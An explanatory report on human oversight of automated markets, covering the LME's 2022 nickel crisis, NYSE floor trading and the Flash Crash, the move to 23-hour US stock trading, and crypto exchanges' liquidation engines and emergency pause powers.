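The managers had reasons not to halt trading on 7 March. They thought the price might reflect a real threat to Russian supply, in which case a price limit would have kept the market from reaching the right price. One board member worried that a suspension would only postpone an even bigger move, an objection critics also make to circuit breakers. The exchange had no rules ready for a price limit and expected technical difficulties in introducing one. The committee generally thought the price would probably fall when the market reopened.

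By early evening, some managers doubted that sanctions were the main cause. Russia is also a large producer of aluminium, but aluminium had fallen 3 per cent while nickel had risen 66 per cent. One manager attributed only the first 10 to 15 per cent of nickel's rise to sanctions and the rest to short sellers buying back their contracts.

Waiting may still have been defensible given what they knew. But it made the next morning's monitoring more important, and they left that monitoring to two people who did not know that anyone was waiting for a reason to halt.

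### Positions the exchange could not see

Much of the pressure came from outside the exchange. Traders also make private contracts, called over-the-counter (OTC) trades, which often use the LME's price. When OTC clients lost money and missed payments, the firms on the other side bought nickel on the exchange to protect themselves. The FCA agreed that the interaction between OTC trades and the LME's market was the largest driver of the price moves.

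Oliver Wyman found that three of the ten largest short positions were held entirely over the counter (OTC) and five partly. Their owners had spread them across an average of five member firms. Two clients accounted for more than $2 billion of missed OTC margin calls on 7 and 8 March.

Few traders were willing to sell during the squeeze, so small purchases moved the price a long way. On the morning of 8 March, traders with short positions bought back only about 1,400 lots, or 8,400 tonnes. The two main buyers stopped placing orders as the price crossed $100,000, and it then fell.

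The exchange could not have seen the full OTC positions that night, partly because of its own earlier decisions. In 2021 it consulted traders about requiring them to report these positions, but dropped the idea when they objected that it would duplicate other reporting. It also had the power to question anyone whose overall position on the exchange passed 6,000 lots, but did not do so routinely. Oliver Wyman thought that consistent questioning could have revealed large OTC risks.

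### The cancelled trades

At 9 a.m. on 8 March, managers agreed to cancel every nickel trade made since midnight. The exchange announced the decision at 12:15 p.m., according to Freshfields' *The English Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of LME nickel crisis claims*. The FCA valued the trades at $13.4 billion, while summaries of the later litigation usually give about $12 billion.

The exchange had calculated that the morning's prices would require margin calls of $19.7 billion, which could have made several member firms default. Cancelling the trades avoided that danger at the expense of people who had sold nickel at high prices. Stephenson Harwood's *Court of Appeal finds for London Metal Exchange* reports that the hedge fund Elliott Associates claimed to have lost $456 million in profits. Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street sued the exchange. Tobin and Desai (2023), in *London Metal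 Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*, quote Jane Street's argument that traders need confidence that an exchange will respect trades made in good faith.

The High Court rejected the claims in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024. City AM's *Elliott's appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed* quotes the appeal judges' ruling that the law required the LME to have the power to cancel trades after an extreme price move. The judges accepted that Elliott's contracts were property but found no infringement because the contracts had always been subject to that power, according to Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*.

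The rulings settled only whether the cancellation was lawful. Five months after the appeal, the FCA fined the exchange for failures in the night desk's controls.

### What has changed since

By the time nickel trading resumed on 16 March 2022, the LME had introduced a daily limit of 15 per cent on price moves in either direction. Aluminium and copper now have a limit of 12 per cent. Based on the closing price on Monday 7 March, the nickel limit would have been about $55,300 the next day. The price passed that level before 4:42 a.m., so the limit would have stopped the rise before the desk switched off the bands. On the Monday, it would have taken effect within hours of the opening. Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025) treats the adoption of this limit as notable, given the LME's argument that the FCA had not found the exchange's bands capable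 of preventing the disorder.

A daily limit protects the market overnight only if the night desk cannot switch it off as easily as it switched off the bands. The exchange's 2025 statement does not specify who can suspend the limit.

The LME now also requires weekly reports of OTC positions. A weekly report could miss a position that someone builds in a few days, but the largest short positions of 2022 had existed since well before February of that year. In February 2025 the FCA changed its rules to address the risks from large OTC positions, and it supports giving exchanges access to data about them.

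Oliver Wyman recommended that the exchange write plans for several kinds of extreme event and rehearse them with member firms. In March 2023 the LME announced changes that included better real-time monitoring. That month it also resumed nickel trading during Asian hours, a year after the crisis.

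## Do markets work better when people stay on the floor?

The night staff at the London Metal Exchange could see the price of nickel but did not know that member firms were running short of cash. On a trading floor, such news travels by word of mouth. Some sociologists therefore think that exchanges lost something useful when they closed their floors. Researchers have had two chances to test the idea at the NYSE, which still has a trading floor.

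### The case against a fully automated exchange

In Foresight's 2011 history of exchange automation, Daniel Beunza, Donald MacKenzie, Yuval Millo and Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra criticise what they call "impersonal efficiency", the belief that automated trading is inherently superior to trading between people.

They grant that automation brought large benefits. It narrowed the spread between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest a seller will take, which is a cost to anyone who wants to trade immediately. Exchanges now compete to match orders, small investors have direct access to the market, and electronic records make surveillance more effective. But they think automation also created three risks.

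They call one of these risks weak norms. People on a floor deal with the same colleagues every day and can punish bad behaviour. The sociologist Wayne Baker found in 1984 that floor traders froze out colleagues who broke norms, for example by selling while prices were falling. An anonymous electronic market has no such sanction. In August 2004, Citigroup's traders used new software to place many orders at once in a European bond market. That market depended on an understanding between banks and governments to keep trading easy. Citigroup made almost £10 million. The British regulator did not accuse it of breaking the law, but made it give up the profit and pay another £4 million.

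Human traders can have weak norms too. In the crash of 1987, some of the dealers on Nasdaq, NYSE's main rival, stopped answering their telephones, while at least some of NYSE's specialists seem to have kept trading. Only the specialists had clear duties to keep the market going. An exchange can also impose such duties on a firm that trades by algorithm.

The next risk is "toxic transparency", a term from the market specialist Stephen Wunsch. On an electronic exchange, everyone can see a quote and whoever posts it must honour it. Displaying a large buy order pushes the price up before the order is complete, and traders who cannot back away in a panic may decide to offer nothing. Beunza, MacKenzie and their colleagues cite the growth of dark pools, private venues that hide orders until they trade, as a sign that people avoid showing what they want.

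They call the remaining risk fragmented innovation, meaning that each firm builds its systems in secret and sees only a small part of the market. One London firm could not always tell whether an exchange had received a cancellation, so its trading algorithms worked from a simulation of the exchanges' rules. After the Flash Crash, a high-frequency trader learned at an exchange's marketing event that his competitors also switched off one of their data channels to gain speed. This seems the most serious problem for oversight, but a trading floor would not remove it, since brokers standing next to each other cannot see each other's code.

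Beunza, MacKenzie and their colleagues expected all three problems to get worse over the next ten years, but they proposed no measure of norms or transparency that could test this prediction.

### How New York kept its floor

For *Blended Automation*, Beunza and Millo (2015) watched the NYSE automate between 2003 and 2012. They visited the exchange 29 times in 2008–10 alone and interviewed its managers, floor staff and people at rival exchanges.

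In 2003 the specialists still ran auctions by hand and hinted to brokers about the orders they were holding. When one broker mentioned a large order to buy, a specialist answered, "I think it's a little heavy", meaning that many others were buying and the broker might do better to come back later. Such hints matter for large orders because a buyer has to reveal something about the order to find a seller, but will move the price if everyone hears of it.

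New federal rules made this way of trading almost impossible. From 2007, NYSE had to respond to any incoming order within a second, while a manual auction could take 30 seconds. At first, the exchange ran software and specialists side by side all day, in a system called Hybrid. The software often traded an order before a specialist could find someone to take it. One specialist complained that "the order walks away from you". Floor trading fell from 19 per cent of volume in 2006 to 11 per cent in the first half of 2007.

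NYSE tried again in November 2008, this time with separate roles for people and software. Software did all the matching in ordinary trading. People ran the auctions at the open and the close, and took over when a share's price moved too far. The specialists became Designated Market Makers, who traded through algorithms for the rest of the day. They gave up their advance view of customers' orders, and the exchange paid them subsidies. By 2009 floor trading was back to 22 per cent of volume. But the new system did not win back the exchange's lost business. NYSE's share of trading in the companies it lists fell from 78 per cent in 2003 to 24 per cent in 2012.

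Beunza and Millo call this arrangement blended automation. It depends on keeping both a data centre and a floor (duplication) and on having software do the work unless something unusual happens (exceptionality). They compare it to an aeroplane, where the autopilot flies most of the route and the pilot handles take-off, landing and turbulence.

The daily auctions address the problem Bainbridge identified, that operators lose skills they don't use. Someone who sets an opening price every morning regularly practices the task they will have to do in a crisis. Beunza and Millo doubt that this practice is enough in the long run. It may maintain the skills of experienced people without training their successors, and firms that earn more from algorithms have less reason to invest in floor staff.

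### Cancelled trades in the Flash Crash

The crash of 6 May 2010 came 18 months after NYSE introduced the new system. When a share's price passed a set limit, called a liquidity replenishment point, NYSE stopped automatic matching of orders in that share and handed it to its market maker. Beunza and Millo report about 50 of these slowdowns on a normal day and more than 70,000 on 6 May. The second figure is hard to reconcile with a chart in slides from the SEC (2010), which tracks the slowdowns through the day on a scale that ends at 1,200. The higher figure may count repeated triggers in the same share.

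Afterwards the exchanges cancelled the trades with the most extreme prices. Beunza and Millo take these counts from the regulators' preliminary report:

| Exchange | Trading floor | Cancelled trades |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE | Yes | 0 |
| NYSE Arca | No | 4,903 |
| Nasdaq | No | 12,306 |
| BATS | No | 1,094 |
| Direct Edge | No | 1,816 |

NYSE's three rivals cancelled a total of 15,216 trades. Arca, which NYSE owned, also cancelled thousands, so ownership and brand do not explain the difference. Beunza and Millo attribute it to the people on the floor. As Procter & Gamble's shares fell, brokers ran to the market maker's post and conferred. They knew of no news that could explain the fall, and a trader who was there told Beunza and Millo that market makers had to remember that "what's happening everywhere else is not real". The shares fell to about $39 on other exchanges but only to $56 on NYSE.

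But the number of cancelled trades is a crude measure. Beunza and Millo say that the exchanges cancelled trades more than 20 per cent away from the earlier price. According to *“Flash Crash” on May 6, 2010* (2011), an article in the *Review of Futures Markets*, Nasdaq cancelled only trades more than 60 per cent away. A trade at half the earlier price could therefore go uncounted. The counts also aren't adjusted for how much each exchange traded.

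A larger problem is that NYSE had slowed its electronic trading while other exchanges had not. A market that stops matching orders automatically won't produce a trade at one cent, whether or not anyone on its floor uses good judgment. Traders who still wanted to sell could send their orders to exchanges with few buyers left. The same article gives times for three shares. Procter & Gamble reached its lowest price 83 seconds after NYSE slowed trading in it, and Accenture fell to one cent 104 seconds after. The third share reached its low nearly five minutes before NYSE slowed trading in it. The first two cases fit the idea that NYSE's slowdown pushed the fall onto other exchanges, but the order of events does not prove it.

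NYSE's legal counsel, whom Beunza and Millo cite, argued that the exchange had not withdrawn from the market during the crash, because it handled 26 per cent of trading between 2:30 and 3:00 p.m., compared with 21 per cent on earlier days. This is a reasonable argument, but an average over all stocks and half an hour can hide what happened to a particular stock in the worst two minutes.

Arca is also an imperfect comparison. US rules let an exchange declare "self-help" and bypass another exchange that is responding too slowly. The SEC's slides show that Nasdaq did this to Arca at 2:37 and BATS did so at 2:49, which may have left Arca with fewer orders. NYSE also had technical trouble. For more than five minutes from 2:44, its quotes in 1,665 securities reached the public 5 to 20 or more seconds late, according to ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010). The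 official report did not consider late data the primary cause of the crash.

Regulators took the objection about slowdowns seriously from the start. According to Euromoney's *FX comment*, one of the working hypotheses in the preliminary report of May 2010 was that NYSE's slowdowns may have made matters worse. The SEC's chair said that differing rules across exchanges had aggravated the disruption. The final report by SEC and CFTC staff discusses the slowdowns in a separate chapter on other factors that may have had an impact.

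The official figures show where the cancelled trades took place, but not how many there would have been if NYSE had kept matching automatically or if every exchange had slowed down together. They also can't separate the effect of the market makers' judgment from the effect of the pause that gave them time to use it. The E-mini futures contract recovered that afternoon after a five-second automatic pause, with no trading floor involved.

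### The floor closes

The second test came ten years later. On 18 March 2020, NYSE announced that it would close its floor because several employees had tested positive for the coronavirus, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020). On 23 March, the exchange opened without floor trading for the first time.

Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, used the closure as a natural experiment. They compared NYSE shares with similar shares on Nasdaq, which had no floor to lose, before and after the closure. The method, known as difference-in-differences, estimates the effect as

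> (NYSE after − NYSE before) − (Nasdaq after − Nasdaq before)

Suppose the average spread on NYSE shares rose from 10 cents to 25, while the spread on the Nasdaq shares rose from 10 to 23. The method attributes 13 cents of the NYSE increase to whatever affected both markets, such as the pandemic, and 2 cents to the floor's closure.

*Not so fast, robots* (University at Buffalo, 2023) reports that the study found declines in liquidity (how cheaply and easily people can trade), in how accurately prices reflect value, and in the quality of auctions. Spreads widened, and pricing errors, the short-lived gaps between a share's price and its underlying value, rose by 2 to 6 per cent. A typical error of 10 cents, for example, would have grown to between 10.2 and 10.6 cents. This is small for a single trade but could matter across a whole exchange.

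The effect of closing the floor is hard to isolate because it closed when share prices were plummeting, as WITF's *New York Stock Exchange reopens trading floor after two month closure* (2020) reports. The Nasdaq comparison removes only the part of the turmoil that affected both groups equally. NYSE lists many long-established firms, such as Boeing and General Motors, and if the pandemic made such companies harder to value than their Nasdaq counterparts, the comparison would wrongly attribute that effect to the missing floor.

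The floor's gradual reopening partly tests whether the closure itself mattered, because a shock that merely coincided with the closure would not be expected to reverse on the reopening dates. Some floor brokers returned on 26 May. On 17 June some market makers came back to run auctions by hand, but could not yet accept spoken bids or offers, according to Markets Media's *NYSE Trading Floor Opens Second Phase On June 17* (2020). Ringgenberg and colleagues looked for the mechanism by using the differences between the two stages in who was present and what they could do. They conclude that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. Roesch adds that clients can give a human broker some latitude in how to carry out an order.

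Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, studied the same closure and reached a less favorable conclusion about the floor. They examine the closing auction, which sets the price that many investment funds must use. NYSE lets floor brokers submit orders in the last minutes before the close, when almost nobody else can. A large late order can move the price before other traders have time to respond. If the price then moves back, the closing price probably reflected that order rather than the company's value. Such reversals are more likely on NYSE than on Nasdaq. In their October 2020 draft, Hu and Murphy report that NYSE's closing auctions improved when the floor shut.

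Hu and Murphy make no claim about trading outside the auctions, so Roesch's findings there could be right without contradicting theirs. Brokers may spread useful information during the day and then distort the close with a privilege that other traders lack. But Roesch's summary lists auction quality among the things that got worse, so the two studies disagree about auctions. They may measure quality differently.

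The exchanges' figures don't settle whether markets work better with floor traders, because each exchange has a product to defend. NYSE claimed that its closing auctions improved in the week the brokers returned. Nasdaq's economists reported, in Markets Media's *Are Designated Market Makers Really Better in Stressed Markets*, that closing prices were less distorted on Nasdaq than on NYSE, and that Nasdaq's lead over NYSE's electronic auctions grew by 15 per cent in stressed markets. They blame the late orders for NYSE's weakness, but the gap widened without the floor, which fits the case for floor traders better. *What the NYSE Floor Closure Means*, from the securities industry trade association SIFMA, suggests that more orders went unfilled at the close while the floor was shut.

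### Cheaper trading and dishonest specialists

The small improvement in prices from a floor has to be weighed against what the floor costs. Beunza and Millo cite a 2011 paper by Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld, *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?*, which found that automation narrowed spreads at the NYSE. Until early 2003, people there published the best current prices by hand. Software then took over, for some shares earlier than for others, so the economists could compare shares that had the new system with shares that did not yet have it. Trading became cheaper in the shares of large companies.

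This result is consistent with the floor-closure study. In 2003 NYSE automated one clerical task and kept its specialists, while in 2020 it closed its floor after automating nearly everything else. Automation can make ordinary trading much cheaper even if the last few people on the floor still add something. The 2003 evidence is also of little use for judging how a market behaves in a crash.

Floors have also given people opportunities to cheat. In the 1920s some specialists helped manipulate the shares they were responsible for. In October 2003 NYSE fined five of its seven specialist firms $150 million for habitual abuses, and the firms agreed to pay another $240 million, according to Foresight. Some specialists had traded for themselves before carrying out a customer's order, and others had stepped in unnecessarily between a buyer and a seller. The SEC also accused them of freezing the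 system that matched small orders automatically. The specialists told Beunza and Millo that they couldn't hold an auction while the price kept moving. In 2006 a judge overturned the convictions of leading specialists.

The SEC then took action against the NYSE for failing to police its specialists, and the settlement required the exchange to install surveillance devices. The informal norms that critics of automation admire were not enough to restrain the people who were supposed to enforce them. Dealers away from the floor behaved no better. A 1994 study by William Christie and Paul Schultz found that Nasdaq's market makers avoided prices ending in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their spreads at 25 cents or more.

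NYSE removed one temptation in 2008, when it ended market makers' advance view of orders. But an exchange that wants people on its floor has to give them a reason to be there. NYSE does this partly through privileges, such as floor brokers' late access to the closing auction. Hu and Murphy's findings suggest that this privilege hurts other investors by making prices less accurate.

### Better prices and better oversight

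People can improve a market without overseeing it. A floor broker who passes on a useful hint makes prices more accurate, but he works for his client and cannot stop the matching engine. An operations desk may not improve prices on an ordinary day but still be the only group able to halt trading after a fault.

The market maker who takes over a share in a crisis comes closest to doing both. The exchange assigns the task in advance, and he can see the orders and judge whether a price makes sense. But he also trades for his own firm, so he may not always have the fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer.

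The floor-closure study measures how much people improve prices and provides little evidence about oversight. The closure moved market makers off the floor, but they could still take part in auctions electronically, according to NYSE. A 2 to 6 per cent rise in pricing errors cannot show whether anyone would have caught a malfunction.

The Flash Crash is more informative about oversight, because market makers had to judge whether prices were real. But it was a single afternoon, and the effects of the slowdown are hard to separate from those of the people involved. A better test would compare shares that reopen after a pause through a purely automatic auction with similar shares whose auction a person runs.

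A trading floor does not guarantee that anyone will notice a software fault. NYSE's floor was open in January 2023 when the exchange skipped most of its opening auctions, but staff were slow to notice.

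## What changes when a market never closes?

When NYSE's staff found the forgotten backup system at 1:48 one morning in January 2023, they could restart the main system without interrupting anyone's trading, because the exchange was closed. They had almost eight hours before the opening to find the rest of the problem. They missed it, but if the exchange had traded all night, they would not have had those hours.

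### The work people do after the close

In the evening, brokers and fund managers must agree on what they traded that day. A manager who bought 50,000 shares for ten funds tells the broker how to divide them. The broker compares its records with the clearing house's, and if they differ by 100 shares, someone has to find out why. SIFMA (2026), which held a roundtable with exchanges, brokers, investors and regulators, reports that firms also use the night for risk checks, maintenance and recovery from faults. Much of this work runs in batches that assume trading has stopped, often for more than an hour.

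Checking records is easier when positions aren't changing. A firm that checks them during trading has to choose a cut-off time and make every system use it. Otherwise the records won't match, even if nobody made a mistake.

A close also gives people time to consult each other. After the market shut on the day of the Flash Crash, officials from several exchanges agreed on a standard for cancelling trades. Companies often publish their results outside main trading hours so that investors can read them before reacting. A close can also limit the damage from a fault, since one that begins ten minutes before an exchange shuts can produce bad trades for only those ten minutes.

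The hours when a market is closed help human oversight only if people use them. Knight Capital's warning emails began 89 minutes before the market opened, and staff generally did not read them.

### Twenty-three hours a day

Five US exchanges (Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, Cboe EDGX, MEMX and 24X) were due to begin trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, on Sunday 6 December 2026. The SEC approved their plans on condition that the official price feeds could also run overnight, according to Mondaq (2026). Trading would start at 9 p.m. New York time on Sunday and end at 8 p.m. on Friday, with a pause from 8 to 9 p.m. Monday through Thursday. The main New York Stock Exchange is keeping its existing hours, according to UA.News' *US exchanges launch 23-hour stock trading from December 6*.

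In the week before the launch, Marketplace's *Why are exchanges moving to 23-hour-a-day trading?* reported that 23-hour trading would begin that Sunday. The figures below predate the launch, so they cover firms' plans and trading on smaller venues, not the exchanges' own first sessions.

US shares already trade at night on four of these smaller venues, known as alternative trading systems. SEC staff found that overnight trading made up about 0.9 per cent of share volume in August 2026, but was 359 per cent higher than a year earlier. It averaged $7.4 billion a day, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street is preparing for a stock market that never sleeps*.

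More than three-quarters of the US institutional traders that Bloomberg Intelligence polled opposed an all-night market. Their concerns included staffing, volatility and having too few people to trade with. In a separate survey, only 27 per cent of brokers planned to extend their US desks' hours into the night. Morgan Stanley planned to offer overnight trading, while Fidelity said it would wait until its technology, operations and support teams were ready.

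Another survey, by the financial technology company Broadridge, SIFMA and the research firm The ValueExchange, found that 40 per cent of firms intended to offer the longer hours by the end of 2026. But 42 per cent had not decided how their operations would cover those hours, according to NewsBreak's *40% of Firms Aim to Offer Near 23-Hour Trading by Year-End* (2026).

### One hour for maintenance

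These exchanges previously offered trading from 4 a.m. to 8 p.m., so the new schedule takes most of its extra hours from the weeknights:

| | 16-hour day | 23-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| Open hours a week | 80 | 115 |
| Closed each weeknight | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| Closed over the weekend | 56 hours | 49 hours |
| Full-time people needed to fill one seat | 2 | 2.9 |

Engineers can still make large changes at the weekend, but they can't always wait until Saturday to fix a fault that appears on a Tuesday. About four and a half hours after the failed check in January 2023, NYSE's staff wrongly believed they had fixed everything. On the new schedule, an exchange in that position would have to delay its reopening, switch to a backup or trade with a fault its staff did not yet understand.

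Chuck Mack, a Nasdaq executive, described the longer trading day as one more requirement for systems already designed with maintenance, backups and updates in mind. Protos' *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca to start 23/5 trading next week* quotes him and also notes that in August 2013, a flood of connection attempts from NYSE Arca contributed to a failure of Nasdaq's price feed and a halt in trading. Mack is right that engineers can replace parts of a running system, but they need spare equipment and a way to undo each change. SIFMA's panellists also warned that firms would have to redesign any processes that depend on a long break.

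The exchanges have kept a long overnight break for shares undergoing complicated changes. Suppose a company splits each $200 share into two worth $100. Every broker has to double its clients' holdings and adjust their waiting orders before the next trade. If a system still allowed only trades within 20 per cent of $200, it would reject every order near the correct price. Under new rules, the exchange that lists the company halts trading in its shares between 8 and 9 p.m. the evening before such a change and resumes it at 8 a.m. The same rules apply to mergers, large dividends, new trading symbols and several other events, and all other exchanges must observe the halt.

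### Who will be awake?

A full-time employee works about 40 hours a week, so an exchange needs about 2.9 people to keep one seat occupied for the new 115 hours, compared with two for the previous 80. Allowing each person six weeks a year for holiday, training or sick leave raises the 2.9 to about 3.3, so a desk with two people always on duty would need six or seven employees. A cryptocurrency exchange, which is open all 168 hours of the week, would need 4.2 people per seat, or about 4.7 with leave.

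One subject of the SEC's roundtable on 17 September 2026 was how to find people to work overnight. Ryan O'Sullivan, a head of trading at the bank BNP Paribas, told the roundtable that nobody of any age wants to spend the night alone in a dark New York office. Nasdaq had advertised a job from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. with up to $10,000 towards student loans. Researchers at Crisil Coalition Greenwich, a consultancy that surveys institutional traders, also report worries about traders' physical and mental health, according to InvestmentNews' *Buy-side traders raise concerns over risks tied to 24/7 equity trading*.

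Firms can avoid night shifts by using staff in Asia, where it is daytime during the US night, but those staff still need briefing and authority. The London Metal Exchange had staff working in Hong Kong when the price of nickel roughly doubled in 2022, but they lacked both.

One of the roundtable's panels covered shorter maintenance windows, backup systems, cybersecurity and staffing, according to the agenda published by Markets Media. A legal commentary on the event (Mondaq, 2026) argues that having someone "on call" is not enough if that person lacks system access, authority or technical support. It recommends that firms rehearse incidents with their actual night staff and test who may make which decisions and how fast they can restore a system. The roundtable created no new rules.

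Surveillance also has to change, because software tuned to daytime trading can miss abuse at night. Suppose an alert sounds when one trader accounts for more than 1 per cent of a share's daily volume. If only 0.9 per cent of that volume trades overnight, one trader could be on one side of every overnight trade without triggering the alert. A threshold suited to night trading would catch this, but it would also produce more false alarms for a smaller team to review.

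Since 29 June 2026, the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), a clearing house, has operated around the clock from Sunday evening to Friday evening. It can therefore guarantee an overnight trade immediately, which protects the buyer if the seller fails before morning. However, many banks keep ordinary hours, so NSCC could discover at 2 a.m. that a firm owes it money the firm cannot send until its bank opens.

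Before the change, NSCC was considering larger capital requirements for firms that trade overnight. It was also considering separate agreements on who may act for a firm at night, according to its parent company, DTCC. Such an agreement would at least require each firm to name someone before an emergency.

### The case for longer hours

People already trade US shares at night on venues without a combined official feed of prices, so keeping exchanges shut would not stop them. Some investors told SIFMA they could not judge whether the orders they saw on these venues were real. Moving some of this trading to exchanges, with an official feed running all night, gives investors and surveillance staff a more complete record.

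Longer hours also suit people in other time zones. After South Korean investors regained access to overnight trading in November 2025, volume rose four- to fivefold within a month. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argues that investors who can react to news immediately face less risk overnight and that prices become more efficient. Some evidence supports this. Researchers at SIFMA's roundtable estimated that about 10 per cent of price discovery, the process by which new information reaches prices, takes place overnight, and nearly 20 per cent for international companies.

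Night trading is expensive, though. Spreads are about three times as wide as during the day for shares that trade every night, and can be 10 to 20 times as wide for less active shares. In August 2026, 15 shares made up about half of overnight volume, compared with 256 in the regular session. These figures come from the smaller venues, and trading may become cheaper as more firms join the exchanges' sessions.

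Older research suggests that trading itself makes prices move. In the second half of 1968, US exchanges closed on Wednesdays so clerks could catch up on paperwork. Kenneth French and Richard Roll showed in 1986 that prices moved much less over two days that included one of these closures than over two ordinary trading days, although the rest of the economy was working as usual. They thought most of the difference came from traders acting on private information and a smaller part from pricing errors. If that still holds, longer hours will bring information into prices sooner but add some pricing errors.

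Patrick Blonien and Alexander Ober reach a more specific conclusion with a mathematical model of large investors, described in Kellogg Insight's *Day Trading, Meet All-Night Trading* (2026). A daily close brings buyers and sellers together by giving everyone a reason to trade at the same time, which makes large trades cheaper. In a busy market such as Nasdaq, closing for a few minutes is enough for this benefit, while quiet markets might do better with a shorter day than they have now. Competition can still push exchanges in quiet markets to stay open all the time, against their traders' interests. The model does not account for how long engineers need for repairs.

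The automatic protection is looser at night as well. During the main session, a large company's shares can usually trade only within 5 per cent of their recent average price. The overnight limits are based on the 4 p.m. closing price and the last trade as of 7:30 p.m., and are set 20 per cent below the lower price and 20 per cent above the higher one. If those prices were $100 and $104, overnight trades could range from $80 to $124.80. A typing error that moved the price by 15 per cent would not be blocked. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca reduce this risk by refusing overnight orders that do not specify a price.

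Tighter bands could block trading after real news, because the overnight reference price does not move with the market. In their filing for the LULD Plan, which sets the bands, the exchanges call the overnight bands temporary and promise to use data from the first phase to design new ones. People will therefore revise the bands only after investors have traded under them.

Bruce Markets, which runs one of the overnight venues, announced in September 2026 that it also planned continuous weekend trading in US shares, according to PEAK6, one of its investors.

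### How a crypto exchange closes a losing position

Cryptocurrency exchanges have no nightly or weekend break, although Protos reports that they may stop for a few minutes of maintenance every couple of weeks. This affects how they handle trades made with borrowed money. A traditional clearing house can ask a firm for cash and give it until a set hour to pay. Many crypto exchanges have no claim on a trader beyond the trader's deposit, and the price may keep moving all night, so they sell the position before the deposit runs out.

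Suppose Ana deposits $1,000 and buys futures on 100 coins at $100 each, a position worth ten times her deposit. The exchange's liquidation engine, the software that closes failing positions, works roughly as follows.

1. The exchange continually revalues her position. It typically uses a reference price drawn from several markets, so that one strange trade does not ruin her.
2. It requires her to keep at least 5 per cent of the position's value. At $95 she has $500 left and needs $475. Just below $94.74 she no longer has enough.
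3. The engine takes over the position and starts to sell it. Nobody at the exchange approves the sale, and Ana can no longer stop it.
4. Her deposit covers losses down to a price of $90. If the engine sells at $92, there is $200 left over, which goes either to her or to the exchange's insurance fund, depending on its rules. If it sells at $88, the fund has to pay the missing $200.
5. If the fund cannot cover the loss, the exchange closes the positions of traders who are winning. It usually starts with those who have large profits and a lot of borrowed money.

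This last step is called auto-deleveraging. Suppose the price has fallen to $85 and the insurance fund is empty. Ben sold futures on 100 coins at $110, so he has a paper profit of $2,500. The exchange closes his position against Ana's at $90, the price at which her deposit ran out, and he receives only $2,000. The other $500 covers the part of Ana's loss that exceeds her deposit.

Ben has done nothing wrong, and he may be worse off than the $500 suggests. If he also owns 100 coins and sold the futures to protect himself against a fall in their price, he now owns the coins without the protection. He could sell the coins, but that would push the price down further.

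The engine's own sales can also push the price down. When it sells Ana's position, the lower price may take other traders below their minimum, so the engine sells their positions too. These sales can cause a collapse even if the software follows its rules correctly for every account.

### The cascade of 10 October 2025

On Friday 10 October 2025, after the main US stock session, President Trump announced an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. It was late evening in Europe and early Saturday morning in East Asia. Cryptocurrency prices were already falling and dropped further within minutes. Bitcoin lost more than a tenth of its value during the day, and some smaller coins briefly lost more than half. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidated positions belonging to about 1.6 million traders in 24 hours, the largest total it had recorded.

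Several exchanges used auto-deleveraging. On Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on its own blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly), the procedure closed profitable positions on a large scale. Defenders of the procedure said it kept the exchange solvent without outside money, while some professional traders complained that they had lost their hedges.

At Binance, the largest crypto exchange, part of the problem was how people had chosen in advance to value a token called USDe. The token was designed to be worth a dollar, and traders could use it as security for their positions. Binance valued it using trades on its own exchange, where the price fell to about 65 cents while staying much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Traders' security therefore appeared to shrink, and the engine liquidated some traders' positions. Four days earlier, Binance had announced a better way of pricing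 two other tokens, but the change was not due until 14 October.

Staff could do little about individual liquidations while they were happening. Afterwards Binance paid about $283 million to users who had lost money because of the three tokens' prices, and changed how it calculated those prices. The payments could not reverse the effect of the forced sales on prices outside Binance.

A software error stopped the blockchain of the decentralised exchange dYdX for about eight hours. Because the exchange has no central operator, restarting the whole system required people in many places to wake up and follow the same repair instructions in the right order. When the blockchain resumed, some of the independent operators who run its computers were slow to restart the service that supplied prices, so the exchange processed trades and liquidations at out-of-date prices. dYdX later proposed to compensate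 affected traders with up to about $462,000.

US regulators are considering how far ordinary derivatives markets should follow crypto into round-the-clock trading. The CFTC planned a discussion on the subject for 15 December 2026, with sessions on margin and weekend volatility controls, according to CoinGape's *CFTC Names Wall Street and Crypto Giants for Dec.15 Talks* (2026).

### Emergency powers behind the code

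People can still change the outcome in a decentralised finance market after its software is in place, although supporters often say that code alone runs these markets. An incident on Hyperliquid showed this on 26 March 2025. A trader built a short position of about $4 million in futures on JELLY, a small, thinly traded token, and then let it fail while purchases elsewhere drove the price up. Hyperliquid's rules passed the failed position to a shared fund of its users' money. As the price kept rising, the fund's paper loss grew to around $12 million.

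The validators, who operate the computers that maintain Hyperliquid's blockchain, voted to remove the contract. They settled every position at $0.0095, which was roughly the price at which the short had begun and far below the market price. The fund ended with a profit of about $700,000. The foundation behind Hyperliquid promised to compensate most of the traders who had bet on a rise.

The people who intervened at Hyperliquid met some of the conditions for effective oversight better than the London Metal Exchange's night desk did. They could see the loss growing, had the power to stop it and acted in time to make a difference. Their intentions are harder to judge. They chose a price that rescued the exchange's own fund at the expense of traders on the other side, and traders had no published rule that would have led them to expect it. Critics compared the decision to those of the centralised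 exchanges that Hyperliquid was supposed to improve on.

Lending protocols, programs that let people borrow cryptocurrency against other cryptocurrency, often give emergency powers to a small group. On Aave, one of the largest, a group of guardians can pause a market if enough of them sign. Compound, another lender, let a guardian stop new loans and liquidations but not withdrawals or repayments. The guardian could not lift a pause alone, which limited the harm that one careless or dishonest person could do.

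The power to pause a system helps only if it covers the function that fails. In September 2021, an update to Compound began to give some users far too many of its reward tokens, putting about $80 million at risk. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody had a way to stop the payments and that any change required a seven-day voting process. Compound's staff understood the problem quickly, but getting the authority to act took much longer than the time they had to intervene.

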